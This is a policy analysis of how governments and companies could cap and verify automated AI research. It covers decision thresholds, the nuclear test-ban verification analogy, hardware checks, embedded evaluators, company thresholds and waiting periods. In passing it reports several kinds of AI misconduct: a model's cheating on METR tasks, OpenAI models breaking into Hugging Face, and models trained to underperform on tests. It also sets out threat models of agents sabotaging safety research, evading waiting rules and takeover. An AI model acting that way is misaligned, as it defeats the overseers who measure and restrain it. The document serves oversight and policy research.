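If the damage would be nine times as great as the harm from an unnecessary limit, governments should act once the chance exceeds 10%. If it would be 19 times as great, they should act above 5%. Redwood Research's forecast of a 6% chance of powerful AI by early 2027 falls between these thresholds, so it would justify a limit in the second case but not the first.

This is a strong argument for early limits if the harm could be permanent, because governments can lift a limit but can't undo a loss of control. However, early limits also have drawbacks, including the delayed cures that IFP warned about. AI Futures Project adds that acting early mostly lengthens the period before AI automates coding and has less effect on the faster period afterwards. A country that slowed down alone could also use up its lead over rivals before it most needed the extra time.

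Margins can also be too wide. In the 160-hour example, a generous allowance for error put the cap below what the best models can already do. Governments that accept those numbers are in effect deciding to stop now, and should defend that decision directly instead of presenting it as a technical adjustment. Where they can act quickly, frequent reviews and better measurement would often be a less burdensome protection than a very low cap.

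### Agreement without a shared forecast

People who disagree about when AI will reach a milestone can still agree on what to do when it does. Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether strict limits would already be worthwhile, partly because they have different forecasts of when AI will automate coding. But they all support a moderate trial of limits now and strict limits once AI automates coding.

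Disagreement about how soon a conditional trigger will be reached can even make it easier to negotiate. Suppose a three-month halt would cost a company $10 billion. If its managers see a 5% chance of reaching the trigger in the next two years, their expected loss is $500 million, and they may consider that a fair price for binding their competitors to the same rule. A rival that sees a 60% chance expects to lose far more, but it also has more reason to want the protection the rule offers.

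Sarma and colleagues propose two events that should make planners reconsider long timelines: AI independently completing software projects that last several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. By Anthropic's automation index for August 2026, the second event had happened if "substantially automating" means doing large parts of the work, but not if it means leading the work. Parties to an agreement would have to settle the definition before anyone knows whom it will favour. Otherwise, a company close to the threshold would dispute the measurement, even if it had signed willingly.

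Some rules adjust automatically to the pace of progress. AI Futures Project points out that sceptics may accept a rule allowing only models at least nine months old to help with AI research, because old models are nearly as good as new ones if progress is slow. The newest model would have 2.6 times the horizon of one nine months older if horizons double every 196 days, and more than eight times if they double every 89 days.

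The deeper disagreements may remain under any rule about dates. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews conducted in 2025 with 25 researchers from AI companies and universities. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees largely agreed on the path to AI systems that can develop AI on their own, but not on what would happen after that. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers. The sample may overrepresent people already interested in the subject, since 157 of the 182 researchers invited did not take part.

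They were split on whether governments should set fixed red lines, but almost all favoured more transparency. Seventeen of the 25 also expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their most capable research systems for internal use. If so, a trigger that depends on released models could be reached months late, even if the parties had chosen its value well.

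## How rivals could check each other's numbers

If companies keep their most capable research systems for internal use, rivals cannot test them and have to rely on the developers' own figures. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem when they agreed in 1974 to limit the size of underground nuclear tests, because each could measure the other's tests only from a distance. American officials spent most of the 1980s accusing the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, largely because their method overestimated the size of Soviet tests.

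### A cap of 150 kilotons

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to a yield (explosive energy) of 150 kilotons of TNT, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100, but his defence secretary insisted on at least 150. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) says that seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of these limits, and that the two governments probably settled on 150 because it interfered least with American weapons programmes. Designers can't predict a yield exactly, so the treaty tolerated one or two slight accidental breaches a year.

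Stations all over the world detect an explosion of this size, so neither side could hide one. The hard part was estimating how large it had been. Analysts did this in two steps:

1. They measured the P waves, the first seismic waves to arrive, at many stations and averaged the results into a magnitude. Magnitudes are logarithmic, so one extra unit means waves ten times as high.
2. They converted the magnitude into a yield, using a formula fitted to past explosions of known yield.

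The United States knew few Soviet yields, so it estimated them with a formula based on its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. But the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs P waves, while the rock under the Soviet test sites is cooler. An explosion of the same size therefore produced a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. American scientists saw this effect as early as 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

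Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the Nevada formula for large explosions:

log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95

After 1976, the magnitudes of the largest Soviet tests rose to about 6.2. Without a correction for the rock, the formula gives 1.25 × 6.2 − 4.95 = 2.80, and 10^2.80 is about 630 kilotons. Analysts correct for the rock by subtracting the bias between the two sites from the magnitude before applying the formula. Evernden and Marsh put the bias at 0.45 for the main Soviet site, which lowers the magnitude to 5.75 and the yield to about 173 kilotons.

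| Correction | Magnitude used | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.20 | 630 kilotons |
| 0.20, the US government's value from 1977 | 6.00 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's value | 5.75 | 173 kilotons |

The US government's correction made a test near the limit look more than twice its actual size. Van der Vink and Paine explain that an Air Force panel had chosen a correction about half as large as the data suggested, because it wanted to be sure it never underestimated a Soviet test. That choice made false accusations more likely, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly reported "likely" Soviet violations.

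The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had introduced even the small correction to avoid confronting Moscow over tests that had appeared to reach 300 kilotons. But surface waves, which mostly avoid the hot rock, supported a large correction. Yields calculated from them were only a third to a quarter of the uncorrected P-wave figures.

The remaining excess over 150 kilotons did not prove cheating either, since a slight error in the formula could explain it. In *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, Sykes (1991) fitted a formula to the Soviet site itself, and that formula gives about 150 kilotons for a magnitude of 6.2.

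### The joint experiment of 1988

In the Joint Verification Experiment, the American and Soviet governments each let the other measure one of their tests on site. Technicians lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and timed how fast the shock wave crushed it. According to press reports that Sykes cites, American instruments measured the Soviet test at 115 kilotons and Soviet instruments measured it at 122. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated 113 kilotons from seismic waves.

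Analysts now had both a seismic magnitude and an independent foreign measurement of the yield for a Soviet explosion. They could use the two numbers to check the formula for the Soviet site instead of guessing how the site differed from Nevada. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the experiment led to the treaty's ratification in December 1990.

The experiment also showed the limits of on-site measurement. The cable method gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons for the American test, above the treaty limit, while Soviet seismic stations measured 140. US officials said the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so a legal test of 140 kilotons could have read as high as 182. An error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable could shift the result by 50 kilotons. The State Department declared that the test had complied with the treaty.

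Using better data, Sykes later estimated that five Soviet tests between 1976 and mid-1988 had yields of 157 to 170 kilotons. He considered all five consistent with compliance, but he could not rule out breaches of 10% or less.

Van der Vink and Paine, who favoured a complete test ban, blame politics more than seismology for the long dispute. The cable method works only for tests announced in advance, so it could not have verified a complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine quote a former Pentagon official who wrote that some of his colleagues saw this limitation as an advantage, because time spent on the method would delay a complete ban. Opponents of an AI cap could similarly delay it by demanding more certainty than any measurement can provide.

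### Random errors and biases

*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1988) distinguishes random errors, which vary unpredictably from one measurement to the next, from systematic errors, which always point the same way. Random errors are little help to a country that wants to cheat. If 95% of estimates fall within a factor of two of the true yield, a 300-kiloton test has only about a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at or below the 150-kiloton limit. The chance that two such tests would both go undetected is about 1 in 1,600.

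Combining independent methods reduces random error further. If each of Z methods is accurate to within a factor of K, their combination is accurate to within a factor of K^(1/√Z). For example, three methods that are each accurate to within a factor of two are together accurate to within a factor of about 1.5.

This calculation does not correct an error that all the methods share. If computer-scored benchmarks all overstate progress on real research, averaging them will give a more precise estimate that is still too high.

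The Office of Technology Assessment considered a systematic error most open to abuse when it is large, one side can exploit it, and the other side has not recognised it. Many errors in AI tests fit this description, because a developer knows which tests it trained its model for and which harness produces the model's best results, while a rival sees only the score.

### Where the comparison fails

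A company can double the pace of its research without any effect that an outsider could measure. Unless the company cooperates, rivals can therefore do little more than roughly estimate its chips and electricity use and test the models it releases.

Calibration is also harder for AI research. The 1988 experiment worked because a nuclear explosion has a definite yield, which a second method can measure. Nobody knows how much AI has actually accelerated progress at any company, so METR's estimate can't be calibrated against a known value. Rivals could still compare their methods by testing the same open-weight model with their own tasks and harnesses. This would expose differences in scoring, much as the Alaskan test exposed the bias in the Nevada formula, but it would not show whether a score tracks research ability.

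The Soviet Union had few ways to disguise a large nuclear test. Exploding a bomb in a big underground cavity weakens the seismic waves, but the Office of Technology Assessment found no credible way to hide an explosion above 10 kilotons from a good seismic network. An AI developer has more ways to hide its progress, since it can train a model to do badly on a test or leave its best model out of the evaluation.

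The two governments could also tolerate a slow dispute. American officials first accepted the need for a correction in 1977 and waited eleven years for a calibrated Soviet test. Both countries had been free to test larger warheads until the treaty took effect in 1976, and the Nixon and Ford administrations judged that an undetected breach would bring little military advantage. An undetected breach of a cap on AI research could matter much more, because if AI is already speeding up AI research, a small illegal lead would grow with each generation of models.

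### What each check could confirm

No single check covers all the quantities that a cap might use:

| Means of checking | What it could help confirm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Pace of progress, AI's share of research, scores of unreleased models | Few people, and limits on what they may see or publish |
| Confidential reports | Compute by purpose, spending, staff numbers | The company supplies the figures |
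| Whistleblowers | Whether reported figures are false | Someone has to notice and take the risk |
| Hardware attestation | Which software and model a chip runs | Useless for undeclared chips |
| Network taps | Whether chips are training or only running models | Cannot show the purpose of the work |
| Cryptographic proofs | That a declared calculation gave a declared result | Expensive, and limited to declared work |
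| Intelligence | Location and approximate size of hidden data centres | Reveals little about the research inside |

Confidential reports are the easiest to start with, since companies already hold much of the data for Chan and colleagues' metrics. A government could check a company's figures against its tax filings and electricity bills without revealing any of these to competitors.

Whistleblowers add a check on these reports, because a company would usually need several people to falsify its records. In its August 2026 report, IFP asks Congress to protect whistleblowers as part of new transparency rules, which would also cover incidents and how companies manage risks from automated research. Whistleblowers may become less useful as agents take over more of the work, since fewer employees will know enough to report a violation.

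### Checks built into the hardware

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes technical checks that two companies, Amodo and Lucid Computing, are developing. It lists three claims that a developer might want to prove:

- Certain chips only run models and do not train them.
- The model on those chips is a particular one that has passed agreed tests.
- A training run follows agreed code and uses agreed data.

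Hardware attestation is the natural way to check the second claim. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a statement of which software and model it has loaded. The statement identifies the model by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model's files.

This would suit a waiting period, or AI Futures Project's idea of allowing only models at least nine months old to help with research. A developer would register a model's hash when training finished, and inspectors could later check the date without seeing the model. But even slight retraining produces a new hash, so the parties would have to decide whether a retrained old model counts as new. They would also have to trust the manufacturer, because anyone with the keys could forge the statements.

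A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Chips that train a large model together exchange far more data than chips that answer separate requests, so the volume of traffic gives a first indication of what they are doing. Inspectors can check more precisely by recomputing part of the work:

1. The tap records hashes of the traffic, so the developer cannot rewrite its logs later.
2. The developer declares what each piece of work was.
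3. Inspectors choose pieces at random and run them again on machines they trust.
4. They compare the results, allowing for small numerical differences between chips.

Inspectors can check a developer's declarations with a modest random sample. If 1% of the pieces are not what the developer declared, a random sample of 300 has a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of including at least one of them. If the share is 0.1%, inspectors would need about 3,000 pieces for the same chance. A larger data centre does not require a larger sample, but more research can be hidden in 0.1% of it.

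To recompute a result, inspectors' machines need access to the model. Cryptographic proofs could avoid this. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that an agreed program produced a certain result without revealing its private inputs, such as the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Producing these proofs takes many times more computation than running the program, so they are better suited to small calculations than to a frontier training run.

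Amodo is building a pilot of the recomputation method on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips, which is far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 of them. Both companies would also benefit from more spending on verification, so their confidence that it is possible deserves some caution. Lucid's test facility may produce stronger evidence, because a government-funded team there attacks the mechanisms, has technical authority over the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes.

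Even if all of this works, it will verify compute and which models are running rather than the pace of research. Research agents looking for better algorithms would pass a check that chips only run models and don't train them, because the agents work by running models. A model's practice attempts in reinforcement learning would also pass if the training happened elsewhere. Hardware checks could support a ceiling on training runs or a waiting period, but verifying a cap on Anthropic's automation index or on AI-attributable acceleration would require people inside the company.

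### Six evaluators at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given METR this kind of access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may object publicly to a redaction but may not reveal what Anthropic removed.

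UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who study alignment risks. The company compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors at the largest banks.

METR had much less evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. The non-public material included five passages redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. This was enough for METR to find serious gaps in the argument. It concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. But METR could not have measured the company's pace without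 the wider access it had for its November assessment.

Anthropic therefore delivered much of the access it had promised, but because of its redactions, readers of the assessment saw far less. The redactions may still be as narrow as Anthropic promised, because a narrow category of information can contain most of the evidence about how a company made its research faster. CNA quotes a person familiar with earlier negotiations who similarly says that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Because of the redactions, a competitor who wants to rely on METR's estimate of the acceleration has to trust METR's judgement.

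Barring evaluators from seeing a model's architecture could also prevent some checks completely. Evaluators might not learn the model's parameter count, and so could not use it to estimate training compute. METR would then have to rely on records of chip use.

Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is the only organisation in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information than those in the lowest and may publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions as METR.

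The most common criticism is that the team is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, another security firm, welcomes the arrangement as the kind of oversight people have been asking for.

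Krell is right that six people cannot follow the 30,000 agents that Anthropic runs at once on its main platform. But they could read all of the roughly 50 transcripts a week that its automated monitoring system passes to people, and spend the rest of their time testing whether the system misses anything. Whether six is enough depends on how far they can rely on that system, which they would have to test themselves.

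Independence is a harder problem than staffing. Unlike banks, which cannot choose their examiners, Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them. Shortly before the October announcement, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. An evaluator that depends on a company's invitation has reason to avoid offending it, even if a contract protects the evaluator's right to publish. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose any limits on access. Private interviews would give employees a safer way to report false figures.

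OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement. To match Anthropic's terms, it would have to give up the kind of veto it had over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. A cap on both companies would need evaluators at both. If the same organisation evaluated both, it could use one definition of AI research and one baseline, which would make the numbers comparable. It would also know the secrets of two competitors, so each company would want strict rules about which staff could see what.

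### Hidden data centres

Competing governments are unlikely to give each other's evaluators a desk in their leading laboratories. They also have to worry about undeclared facilities.

Inspectors could look for undeclared data centres by counting chips. They would add up how many a country has made and bought, then subtract those in declared data centres. If a country had two million H100s and the inspectors' total were accurate to 1%, up to 20,000 chips could be missing without anyone noticing. At 50% utilisation, those chips would reach the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement in about 28 hours. They could also run research agents for as long as the hidden site had power.

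Rivals could also check each other's electricity use. A building with 20,000 H100s would draw about as much power from the grid as a small town. The chips would be much harder to find if they were spread over a hundred existing factories, but they would also be less useful for a single large training run.

Besides proposing intelligence work, IFP wants the US Commerce Department to track where American chips are sold. Sales records would give part of the chip count, but they would miss smuggled chips and those that China makes itself.

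### Preparing for a deal with China

Several of the 23 recommendations in IFP's report would prepare for verification before any government has decided to limit AI research. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would have a budget of at least $84 million a year and lead a consortium with industry to build prototypes. The consortium would also set up hardware for companies, government and nonprofits to test, organise prize competitions and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Two federal research agencies would fund further work.

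IFP chose measures that cost little or have other benefits, so they would be worthwhile even if automated research proved less dangerous than people fear. The verifiable data centre is the closest equivalent to the 1988 experiment. Engineers from both countries could test their instruments on the same machines, running known workloads, before either country had to rely on the results.

The United States and China now have a channel for such talks. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a hotline for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. China's statement calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. A hotline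 does not verify anything, but both sides will have to agree on what counts as an incident. IFP wants the dialogue to also produce joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare for verification.

China has obvious grounds for objecting to American proposals for pacing AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supports coordination with China but also wants to keep export controls on chips, and writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. IFP's report likewise recommends cooperating with Beijing while tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead. IFP argues that a longer lead gives the United States more time and leverage to manage the risks. For a Chinese negotiator, limiting both countries to the same pace would preserve that lead, and the export controls could widen it.

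The Threshold Test Ban Treaty had less of this problem. Both countries had already tested large warheads, and the limit removed a possible Soviet advantage in high-yield testing. An AI agreement might need to offer China something in return for accepting second place, such as access to chips in data centres that inspectors can monitor. That would be a large concession for an American government that regards chip controls as its main advantage.

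### Keeping secrets while proving compliance

Inspections also carry military risks. Knowing a data centre's location, power supply and network layout would help an enemy sabotage it, and an inspector who saw a model's weights might steal them. China would have particular reason to distrust attestation keys that an American company built into the chips. The United States would worry that visiting engineers might learn how its best models work.

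The usual proposal for reducing these risks is structured transparency. The parties agree in advance on a narrow set of claims that outsiders may check, and everything else stays private, including model weights, training data, customer data and unrelated details of the site. Inspectors might learn that a cluster had performed fewer than 10^24 operations in a training run, but not what the model was for. This works best for claims with a yes-or-no answer, and less well for a judgement like METR's estimate of the acceleration.

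Governments could also share figures only with each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear test yields. Neither published the yields from their joint experiment, and the United States refused to release the yields of earlier Soviet tests even though the Soviet Union had agreed to release them. This protected secrets, but outside scientists had to rely on a newspaper for the numbers they needed to check their governments' claims.

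In the 1980s, those scientists could challenge the accusations against the Soviet Union because seismic records were open to researchers around the world, even though the US government kept its own formula classified. The parties to an AI agreement could keep their figures confidential and still allow similar scrutiny by publishing the formulas, the test procedures and the results of joint trials on open models. Independent researchers could then look for bias in the method without seeing any company's secrets.

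## Limits proposed and adopted so far

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wrote their own thresholds for automated AI research, and each company decides for itself whether it has reached one. None of the limits now in force relies on outside checks. The thresholds differ, so the same speed-up in research could create new duties at one company and none at another.

### Company thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic's models can reach the threshold for automated AI research in either of two ways:

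- The models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, or Anthropic expects them to. It must be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause, and the trend must point to further acceleration.

"Twice as fast" means two years' progress in one. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, their product grows ninefold. At twice that pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

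METR's estimate for October is 1.9 times the old pace, just short of double, though its interval runs up to 2.8. The policy counts the whole speed-up as long as automation is plausibly a substantial cause, so Anthropic can't subtract the part due to other factors. But the new pace must be double the fastest that the company has seen over at least three model generations without significant AI help. If METR's baseline period was unusually slow, the multiple under the policy would be lower than 1.9.

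Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. The February version referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of updates that readers could have taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, a reading the April version rules out. In July the company decided that it would not count if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down by as much, because the overall pace might stay the same. A company that ran short of new chips could therefore automate much of its research without reaching the acceleration threshold. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

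Reaching the threshold does not by itself stop development. Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish reports for outside review. It commits itself to delaying development in only two situations:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
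- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires no delay if a careless competitor is close behind. The first version was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it committed Anthropic to pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee replies that the company could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The new conditions depend on evidence about competitors that Anthropic admits it will often lack.

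The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. High calls for stronger security. Critical also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the company had not yet specified these safeguards.

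Google DeepMind is concerned that models which speed up AI progress could help people build or spread other powerful models unsafely, according to a passage quoted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025). The company's February 2025 framework has one threshold for acceleration and one for automation, and calls for tighter security at both.

| Company and version | Automation threshold | Acceleration threshold |
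|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI could replace all its researchers and engineers at up to five times the cost | Twice the pace without significant AI help |
| OpenAI (Critical), April 2025 | A research agent that outperforms human scientists | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | AI could replace any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast |

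Leaving aside the different baselines, a company that doubled its pace would reach Anthropic's threshold and roughly Google DeepMind's. It would have to reach five times its original pace to meet OpenAI's.

Clymer and colleagues propose a different test, which came out of a workshop with 20 participants from several countries. Under their definition, AI has automated most research once a company would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. The definition is easy to understand, but it is almost impossible to observe whether a company meets it, since no company is likely to try either. Clymer and colleagues intend their thresholds as a way to communicate about risk, not as triggers.

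Even a company's own threshold can be hard to apply. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, experts disagreed about whether the models had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if such an attack did not count, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked. Another interviewee thought the threshold might require a more severe vulnerability, such as one that gives control over the core of an operating system.

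In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model, later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites this and the Hugging Face incident as reasons to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company also paused some of its training for two weeks.

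When a threshold is vague, it makes sense for a company to act once it cannot rule out that a model has reached it, because the company then has to respond before the question is settled. Anthropic did something similar in February. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated research, but found this increasingly hard to establish, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage.

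AI self-improvement may need outside judgement more than cybersecurity does, but it has received less. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that self-improvement was the only category in the safety documentation for GPT-5.5 without an external evaluator.

### The waiting period

Amodei's November essay outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises its five parts:

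1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed testers can block a model's internal training as well as its release.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with employee-like access.
4. A significantly more capable model may not help to improve the next one until a waiting period has passed.
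5. Capability thresholds block the training or deployment of models without matching gains in safety and security.

The waiting period in the proposed law would last 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but may use it for safety and security work. Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. The Straits Times reports that he may lengthen the wait, and that he thinks even a short one stops a new model from immediately working on its successor.

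Inspectors can check a model's age more easily than its capabilities. Enforcing a capability limit requires a score, and METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was either 11 or 71 hours, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating. To enforce a waiting period, inspectors need to know when training ended and which models have been used for research since then. If developers register a fingerprint of each finished model, inspectors can agree on its age even if they disagree about its capabilities.

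How much a wait slows self-improvement depends on the length of the development cycle. Suppose each model needs a certain number of days of research use to help produce its successor. Each generation then takes that long plus the wait:

generations per year = 365 / (development time in days + wait in days)

| Wait | Generations a year, 30 days' development | Generations a year, 180 days' development |
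|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 | 2.0 |
| 14 days | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| 60 days | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| 90 days | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Nine months | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Anthropic's wait would remove about a third of the generations in the fast case but only 7% in the slow one. A fixed wait therefore restricts more as self-improvement speeds up. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so its cycle may already be quite short, unless it trained them at the same time.

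The same numbers can be used in Burtsev's model. If R is 1.2 and development takes 30 days, an advantage takes at least 114 days to double when there is no wait, at least 167 days with Anthropic's wait, and at least 456 days with a 90-day wait.

These figures probably overstate the effect, because researchers can keep working with older models during the wait. A developer could also make fewer but larger improvements, since the wait limits how often it can start using a new model for research, but not how much better each model is than the last.

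The wait also gives people time to examine the new model. METR needs about fourteen days for a single time-horizon evaluation, so a wait of that length leaves almost no time to repeat the test or act on a bad result. A ninety-day wait would be long enough for several evaluations, but not for a randomised trial like METR's second one, which took about six months.

### Ways around the wait

Developers follow pretraining with rounds of reinforcement learning and other adjustments, and they can save a usable copy of the model at any point. If the wait covers only the period after training, a company could start using an unfinished copy weeks earlier. It could also declare training finished early and keep making small improvements during the wait.

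A stricter rule would cover every copy of the model saved during training and restart the waiting period whenever the model changed. A developer that updated its model every week would then never complete even a 14-day wait, so regulators would have to decide which updates were too small to restart it.

A waiting rule would also have to define which models it covers. Anthropic's wait applies to models that advance the frontier, and the proposed law would cover "significantly more capable" ones, so both require a judgement about capability. Suppose the law covered any model at least three ECI points better than the one before. A developer could build five models, each two points better than the last, and none would have to wait. Together they would add ten points, about eight months of progress at 15 points a year. Comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait would prevent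 this. The rule would also have to cover models from other companies, or a developer could do its research with a competitor's newest model.

The exemption for safety and security is probably the hardest part to police, because much research serves both safety and capabilities. For example, an agent that finds out why a model cheats on its training tasks may make the next model more honest and more capable.

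Anthropic has good reasons to want the exemption. It recently found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and Parekh says its models found a large share of them. Without the exemption, it would have to use older models to help defend its newest one.

But the exemption also lets the newest and least tested model work on the safety of its successors, where sabotage would do the most harm. Clymer and colleagues warn that misaligned agents could falsify safety experiments or put dangerous goals into training data.

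### Limits on model age, capability and risk

AI Futures Project suggests a longer wait, with only models that finished training at least nine months earlier allowed to help with AI research. The rule would cover all models, so nobody would have to decide which ones advance the frontier, and a developer would gain nothing by training a model to do badly on tests. Auditors would still have to decide when a model was helping with AI research. The group would like exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to abuse.

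Under this rule, companies would probably release a model to the public before using it in their own research. Governments and outside researchers would then see what it could do before it helped build anything more powerful. The rule would also delay when AI systems become capable enough to sabotage research or align the next model to themselves.

However, nine months is longer than the American lead over China, which AI Futures Project puts at about four to eight months. Chinese companies under no such rule could therefore do research with better models than American companies could. The group still thinks slowing American development is worthwhile. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, because Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models and algorithms.

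A capability ceiling would allow any model to help with research as long as its ECI was below a certain value. If that value stayed fixed, research assistants could never improve beyond it, whereas under an age rule they keep improving, nine months behind the newest models. Like any cap on test scores, the ceiling could be undermined by deliberate underperformance or revisions of the index. AI Futures Project thinks a permanently fixed ceiling would be feasible within one country only if it were fairly high.

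The group's preferred rule would limit risk directly. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's operations cause an existential catastrophe, and a weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a limit. A company could then keep up its pace if it had good safeguards. It would also have a reason to choose safer but less efficient methods and to withdraw a misaligned model.

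As an example, AI Futures Project suggests a limit of about 1% a month. The calculation starts from an 18-month transition, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, the group's illustrative risk of an irreversible AI takeover is 75%, which regulation might reduce to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. If three companies each run a 1% risk for 18 months, the total is

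1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) = 1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%

A monthly limit therefore has to be stricter if the transition takes longer. Over 30 months, the same 1% would add up to about 60%. The group acknowledges that its limit is enormously high and compares it with American aviation rules that allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

The larger problem is that nobody can check the estimates against experience, because a single failure would be irreversible. Two careful assessors could easily disagree about whether a company's monthly risk was 0.5% or 2%. Companies would press assessors for the lower figure, and a hostile government could press for the higher one. AI Futures Project therefore recommends starting with simpler limits while assessors gain experience.

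### Requiring people to understand the research

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would stop work that the people responsible cannot explain, regardless of the models' capabilities. A single audit could cover hundreds of code changes or agent runs.

The audit resembles a thesis defence. No single person has to understand everything, but someone on the team must understand each key aspect. The team must know the design, the code, the main findings and how the analysis led to them. If the team fails, it can appeal. After repeated failures, the company would have to withdraw the affected releases.

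Auditors would examine only a sample of a team's contributions. If the team does not understand a tenth of them, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of including at least one that the team does not understand.

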